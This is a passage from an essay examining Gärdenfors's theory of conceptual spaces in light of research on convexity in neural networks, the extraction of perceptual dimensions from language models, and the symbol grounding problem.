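This works only if the two regions overlap. If stripes help place an animal in the zebra region, Pina may fall outside it, and then there is no overlap for Pina to be at the centre of. Lieto and colleagues also acknowledge that some hybrid systems that combine networks with symbols can handle limited forms of the same problem. Their assessment of networks dates from 2017, and language models now interpret phrases such as "polka-dot zebra" without a geometric layer designed for the purpose. Conceptual spaces may still help explain how the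 models do this.

### Convexity in deep networks

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023), Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark tested whether networks form convex regions without being explicitly trained to. They examined five networks, each for a different kind of data: photographs, text, recordings of spoken digits, movement data from wrist sensors, and images of blood cells. The networks had already learned from unlabelled data, and the researchers measured convexity before and after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples).

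They measured convexity in two ways. For Euclidean convexity, they took pairs of items that the network assigned to the same class and placed ten points on the straight line between their internal representations. They fed these points through the remaining layers and counted how many the network assigned to that class. The other measure, graph convexity, allows for curved spaces. They linked every item to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two items of the same class, and counted how many of the items along the path also belonged to that class.

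Both kinds of convexity were common in all five networks, and fine-tuning generally increased them. If classes were assigned at random, graph convexity would be about 1/C for C classes, or 10% for the ten spoken digits, and the real scores were significantly higher. The more convex a class was before fine-tuning, the better the network tended to recognise it afterwards. But the correlations were only 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so each measure accounts for about 5% or 6% of the variation in recognition. Fine-tuning also used far more than a handful of examples, so the result supports at most indirectly the idea that convexity lets people learn from a few.

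Some of the convexity follows from the design of the networks. In the last step, the network gives each class a score, w_k · z + b_k, where z is the final representation, and chooses the class with the highest score. These scores change at a constant rate along any straight line. If class k has the highest score at both ends of a line, it therefore has the highest score everywhere in between, so its region must be convex. Tětková and colleagues prove this, so only the earlier layers provide evidence of anything learned. The proof would apply even to a class like "grue" if the network had learned to recognise it, so convexity in the last layer can't separate natural concepts from unnatural ones, which is what Gärdenfors wanted criterion (C) to help with.

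Lars Kai Hansen, who led the 2025 *Nature Communications* study, suggests that convexity might emerge naturally as machines learn (Jensen 2025, *Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us*). That is a fair reading for the earlier layers. However, the representations in most of these networks have 768 dimensions, and the study does not reduce them to a few that anyone could interpret.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the convexity of concept regions in image networks correlates with agreement with human behaviour. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, presents its account of the model's visual concepts as a version of Gärdenfors's theory, in which concepts correspond to convex regions and "archetypes" serve as prototypes. But it describes prototypes as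 often being at the extremes of a region, whereas Gärdenfors puts them at the centre. It also attributes some of the convexity to attention, the operation by which such models combine information. Attention produces weighted averages, which always lie between the things averaged.

### Reading taste out of a language model

Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, looked for quality dimensions more directly. They tried to extract them from language models, using the kind of calculation described above. They multiplied a model's internal vector for a food, such as a banana, by its vector for the phrase "a very sweet food", and used the product as the food's coordinate on the sweetness dimension.

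They compared the results with human ratings of 590 foods for sweetness, sourness, saltiness, bitterness, fattiness and umami. The method had to pick which of two foods had more of a given quality, so guessing would be right half the time. With the unmodified language model Llama3-8B, it was right in 53.5% of cases. The vectors for descriptions lay in a different part of the space from the vectors for foods, so comparing them revealed little.

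The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples covering 123 properties. For example, it learned to bring the description "long river" closer to rivers such as the Nile and the Amazon, and to push "short river" away. Accuracy on taste rose to 72.4%. Since the training set was small and did not focus on taste or other perceptual qualities, much of the information about taste was probably already in the model, in a form the original method couldn't read. The sweetness scores of a version also trained on ratings from other perceptual domains correlated at 0.75 with the human ratings. The model still made odd mistakes, such as greatly overestimating the sweetness of coffee with sugar.

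This partly answers the objection about opacity, because researchers can sometimes locate a dimension they have already named. But the method doesn't discover which dimensions the model relies on. Labels can also easily mislead. An older technique finds a direction from a few examples, and if the only example of a sweet food is a banana, the direction may represent yellowness instead of sweetness.

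### Does the network form the level by itself?

These findings count against Gärdenfors if he means that a network can't develop conceptual structure unless someone builds it in. Nobody programmed the Danish group's networks to form convex regions in their earlier layers, or gave Llama3 a sweetness dimension. He could reply that most of these networks received only one kind of data, and cite the 1997 paper's point that builders usually decide the domain of the input in advance. But that reply doesn't apply to language models, which learn from text about almost everything.

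His theory also gives reason to expect such results. Gärdenfors writes that conceptual dimensions "emerge" from self-organising networks, and that this does not commit him to any new entities. If the three levels are perspectives on one system, the conceptual level applies to a network that forms convex regions unaided. Scholz compares a conceptual space to a map, which can show the real shape of a river without being part of the landscape. Several spaces can describe the same mind, just as several maps of the same landscape can be correct.

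The theory gains from this only if the map explains something that the activations don't. To do that, the extracted dimensions would have to reproduce human judgements of similarity, since a set of dimensions forms a conceptual space when distances in it represent similarity. Kumar and colleagues expect a space built from their six taste dimensions to predict these judgements better than the model's original vectors, but they have only tested how well it ranks foods along one dimension at a time.

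## Does the conceptual level give a machine's symbols meaning?

Gärdenfors thinks the conceptual level not only represents similarity but also gives symbols their meaning. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean something to the system itself, not only to the people who use it. This is the symbol grounding problem, and in 1997 Gärdenfors wrote that conceptual spaces "will solve" it.

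### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad imagines a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters it looks up leads only to more characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that symbolic programs seem to be in the same position. A program's output has meaning only because people know what the words stand for and can interpret it.

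The program that derives "x is ripe" from "x is a red tomato" would run just as well if someone replaced each of its predicates with a serial number, though its users could no longer understand the results.

Gärdenfors suspects that the problem is partly artificial. He quotes Stewart, who points out that human words grew out of animal signals that already had meaning. Meaningless symbols came later, when mathematicians from Euclid to Hilbert deliberately removed the meaning from their notation. On this view, it is perverse to strip symbols of meaning and then struggle to put it back. That may be true of human language, but it doesn't help someone building a robot, because the robot's symbols have no earlier meaning to preserve.

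### Rectangles and digits

Gärdenfors's own solution relies on geometric structure, and he borrows a distinction from the psychologist Stephen Palmer to explain why structure matters. Suppose Anna is 60, Ben is 40 and Carla is 20, and their ages are represented by rectangles 6, 4 and 2 centimetres high. If Anna's rectangle is taller than Ben's, and Ben's is taller than Carla's, then Anna's must be taller than Carla's. Palmer calls this an intrinsic representation because the relation "taller than" has the same built-in constraints as "older than".

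Numerals represent the same ages extrinsically. The shapes of "60" and "40" don't make one greater than the other, so a reader needs the rules of decimal notation to compare them. A computer that sorts numerals alphabetically will put "100" before "20". In Gärdenfors's account, an extrinsic representation always needs such a rule, which gives it its meaning. He considers symbolic models extrinsic almost by definition, and neural networks generally intrinsic. His main example of an intrinsic representation is the inner ear, where high tones stimulate cells at the base of a spiral and lower tones stimulate cells further up, so the order of the cells matches the order of the pitches.

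### From regions to meanings

Gärdenfors first rejects two symbolic accounts of meaning. According to one, a sentence gets its meaning from a sentence in an inner language of thought. But this only translates one language into another, and the inner sentence needs a meaning too. The other account, from mathematical logic, maps symbols directly onto things in the world. Fodor admitted that a purely formal process has no access to this mapping, or to whether its symbols refer to anything. The mapping also tends to fix meanings permanently, whereas people's concepts change as they learn.

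Gärdenfors proposes that symbols refer to structures in a conceptual space. The location of the region for "red" determines things the symbol alone does not, such as which new shades the word covers. Meanings can also change gradually. For example, a child who calls every four-legged animal "dog" can shrink the region for that word after meeting some cats.

Gärdenfors concludes that meaning doesn't depend on objects outside the mind. A person can understand "there is a blue tomato in the kitchen" by combining regions for colour, shape and place, even if no such tomato exists. The outside world matters only when someone asks whether the sentence is true. He also thinks that information in a conceptual space needs no transducers, the devices that are supposed to turn sensory signals into symbols.

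He has since extended the theory to most kinds of words. In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, Gärdenfors (2024) proposes that each word, unless it is a noun, draws on a single domain. "Red" concerns only colour, while "dog" combines size, shape, smell, sound and other domains. In the BJKS Podcast interview, he described verbs such as "hit" and "kick" as patterns of force, and verbs such as "heat" and "paint" as changes in a property. He also used the theory to explain why children learn nouns before adjectives. A child encounters a dog's features together, but to learn "red" the child has to separate colour from everything else about red shoes, flowers and fruit.

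Gärdenfors left out verbs such as "speculate" and "hypothesize" because, he said, he had no idea what their underlying space was. The theory therefore gives a definite account of meaning only for words whose spaces someone can describe.

### What connects the space to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several things that researchers call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to internal representations of perception and movement, as when "football" is linked to representations of kicking. Referential grounding links a representation to something in the world. They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. Harnad wanted to ground symbols in sensory images and learned categories, but this only connects one kind of internal representation to another. Their criticism of Harnad applies equally to Gärdenfors, whose regions are also inside the system.

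Palmer's rectangles show why structure isn't enough to give a symbol meaning. The heights 6, 4 and 2 match the three people's ages, but they could also match the prices of three bottles of wine. Someone has to decide which the rectangles represent. Similarly, a machine could represent both weight and loudness as a line starting at zero, and the line alone wouldn't determine which it stood for. An intrinsic representation in Palmer's sense has the right structure without any added rule, but that doesn't give it intrinsic meaning in Harnad's sense.

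Gärdenfors quotes Fodor's question of what relates internal representations to the world. He thinks this is a problem only for those who define meaning by reference to external things. Scholz classifies this position as semantic internalism, the view that meanings are internal descriptions, and notes that it can lead to relativism. If each group's words refer only to its own concepts, two groups with different concepts may have no common standard of truth.

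Gärdenfors tries to avoid this outcome by appealing to how conceptual spaces form. Many basic dimensions, such as temperature and pitch, are closely tied to sensory input. Action also helps form the spaces. In the BJKS Podcast interview, he described how infants learn to coordinate their hands with what they see, and how children discover volume by handling food, sand and water. Scholz calls the resulting position evolutionary pragmatism. On this view, knowledge is relative to practical interests such as survival, but it isn't arbitrary, because the world resists actions based on mistakes.

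The rest of his reply concerns other people. In 2013, Massimo Warglien and Gärdenfors described communication as a "meeting of minds", in which speakers adjust to one another until they reach a fixed point, a state that suits them all. Suppose one speaker calls water "hot" from 50 degrees and another from 60. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, their boundaries become 52.5 and 57.5, and if they keep adjusting this way, both approach 55. Mathematically, a fixed point of an adjustment rule f is a state x for which f(x) = x. Convexity is useful here too, because L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself has at least one fixed point.

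But in this example, any shared boundary is a fixed point. The speakers could settle on 90 degrees just as well as on 55, so agreement alone doesn't connect their word to heat. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a similar point with a thought experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss. A superintelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and starts answering in their place. Its replies may fit the conversation, but it doesn't know which things on land the word "coconut" refers to. Social interaction can help ground words only if at least some participants have other contact with the world.

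Perception and action therefore have to supply most of the connection between symbols and the world. This answer is reasonable, but it differs from the one given in 1997. On this view, light, eyes and a history of successful use link "red" to red things. The conceptual space organises what perception and action supply, and explains how the word extends to new shades. It is part of a solution to the grounding problem, and the outside world has a role in meaning well before anyone asks whether a sentence is true.

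Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a way to fill in the rest, using theories in which an internal state represents something because of its causal and historical relations to that thing. The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* adopts teleosemantic theories, in which a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about. Evolution or learning can give it that function, which fits Gärdenfors's view that evolution shaped the innate dimensions. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system can have states that represent things in this way without having a body or senses, and that some language models do, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback.

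### Robots that have to invent words

In the BJKS Podcast interview, Gärdenfors gave the example of robots on a distant planet. He suggested that they should first arrange their experience along dimensions and then turn the results into symbols, which would give them a new language. He described human language in much the same way, saying that people label the regions they have formed and use the labels to share their inner worlds.

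Suppose one robot has a camera and a thermometer, and finds a group of dark, hot rocks that it labels "zek". Another has a camera and a microphone, so it can't detect heat but finds that the same rocks are dark and crackling. The two robots can learn to use "zek" for the same rocks, although they represent them as regions in different spaces. If the meaning of "zek" were only a region, the robots would mean different things by it. They share the rocks themselves, so the example supports Gärdenfors's later reply better than his claim that meaning needs no outside objects.

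The example shows more about the speed of learning than about grounding, because robots running ordinary neural networks on the same sensors would have the same contact with the planet.

### His view of language models

Gärdenfors (2024) reviews a book by the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith in *Why AI won't take over the world*. He writes that language models find complex patterns in sequences of words but "do not understand the meaning of the words". He adds that they have no intentions behind what they produce, and that they work from text alone, while human conversation also depends on glances, gestures and tone of voice. The claim that they work from text alone was already out of date, because GPT-4 had learned from images too.

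Gärdenfors stresses causal understanding and bodily experience in *AI lacks common sense*, a Lund University article about his Swedish book *Kan AI tänka?* ("Can AI think?", 2024). Small children learn about cause and effect by falling, throwing things and building with blocks. A two-year-old can tell why one person is waving and another is swatting at a fly, but he says an AI system registers only two hand movements.

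The book seems more cautious about the future. In a review also titled *Kan AI tänka?*, the philosopher Lars Bergström (2025) reports that Gärdenfors finds no decisive argument that AI could reach people's general cognitive competence, and none that it couldn't. Gärdenfors also writes that people experience "the world for us", which the brain constructs, and not the world in itself. Bergström objects that there is no reason to believe in a second world behind the one that people experience and science describes. They disagree about the internalism that shaped the 1997 argument, and Gärdenfors evidently still holds a form of it.

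His verdict on language models is hard to derive from that argument. If symbols get their meaning from regions in an internal space, and the world matters only for truth, then the words of a model with suitable regions should have meaning. Researchers have extracted rough dimensions of taste from a language model. Gärdenfors could deny that these dimensions form a conceptual space, or he could say that meaning also requires perception, action and intentions. His recent statements suggest the second answer, which would make the 1997 condition insufficient for meaning.

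### Can text supply the space?

Experiments can show how much of the human conceptual structure a model acquires from text, though they can't settle whether its words refer to anything. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word, which is nearly the reverse of looking up a word in Harnad's dictionary. Llama3-70B produced the exact word 79.5% of the time with one worked example in the prompt and 89.5% with 24. The researchers found similar trends in 66 other models.

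They also tested whether the model was just copying, by pairing a description with a meaningless label and then asking about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

The researchers then compared the distances between the model's internal representations of different concepts. The pattern of distances became stable as they added examples, and the better models had more similar patterns. The distances also correlated with people's similarity ratings on a standard set of word pairs. The correlation was 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. In another test, people had picked the odd one out from three pictures. The model's distances predicted their choice 52.4% of the time, compared with a third for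 guessing.

This is good evidence that learning to predict text can produce a structure of similarities like the human one. It supports Gärdenfors's view that such a structure underlies the use of words, and counts against the idea that a system needs senses to acquire it. But the distances come from the model's full vectors, not from a few quality dimensions. Ningyu Xu and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge "without real-world grounding", which is true of the model's own training. But people who had seen the moon wrote the training text, so the model's structure may depend a good deal on their perception. And a model that gives the right word for a description has still only linked words to other words.

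Language models match people less closely where bodily experience matters most. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, which received the same instructions as the people. Seven of the rated dimensions, such as how exciting a word is, did not concern a particular sense or movement. Six were sensory, such as how far people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were motor, such as how far they experience it through actions of the torso.

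Most correlations on the first seven dimensions were above 0.5, and those on the other dimensions were significantly weaker. The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no sign of lower agreement for GPT-4 on all seven non-sensorimotor dimensions, four of the six sensory dimensions and two of the five motor dimensions. The other three models fell short of human agreement on every sensory and motor dimension.

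These results fit Gärdenfors's view that bodies help to shape the conceptual space, since the gap was generally largest for movement. Qihui Xu and colleagues also found that the models with visual training, GPT-4 and Gemini, agreed better with people on dimensions related to vision. But these models also differ from GPT-3.5 and PaLM in other ways, so visual training may not explain the whole improvement. The test also measures how well a model estimates human experience. A person who has never smelled a rose could give accurate ratings, and a robot with unusual sensors could have well-grounded words and still give ratings unlike any human's.

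### Knowing the dimensions and using them

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied abstract words such as "justice", which don't refer to a single object that people can see or touch. People often explain such words through experience. For "art", someone might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers repeated two earlier experiments on how people explain abstract words, this time with 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

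In the first experiment, each model listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another language model sorted the answers into sensorimotor experience, internal states and emotion, social content, and verbal association. The researchers checked whether the words that led people to mention emotions, for example, also led the models to do so. Averaged over the four categories, the best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, whereas two separate groups of people would reach about 0.97. In the second experiment, which used 236 abstract words and different categories, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models did not reliably do better. When human coders re-sorted three leading models' answers, the average correlation changed by only about 0.014.

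The models did much better when the researchers named the dimensions. When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, emotion and morality, the best one reached a correlation of about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Performance on this task did improve with model size. Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that tracked dimensions such as "sensorimotor" and "social". When they strengthened these features, the models listed more properties of the corresponding kind.

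Of the three studies, this one bears most directly on the link between a symbol and its region. The models hold much of the relevant information and can use it when asked, but the word alone doesn't bring it out as it does in people. If the meaning of a word is a region, as Gärdenfors holds, the models seem to have something like the regions but to connect words to them differently than people do. This difference might partly reflect a tendency to answer such prompts as a dictionary would, since the task records what a model lists. And because Gärdenfors can't yet describe the spaces behind many abstract words, his theory doesn't predict which properties "justice" should bring to mind.
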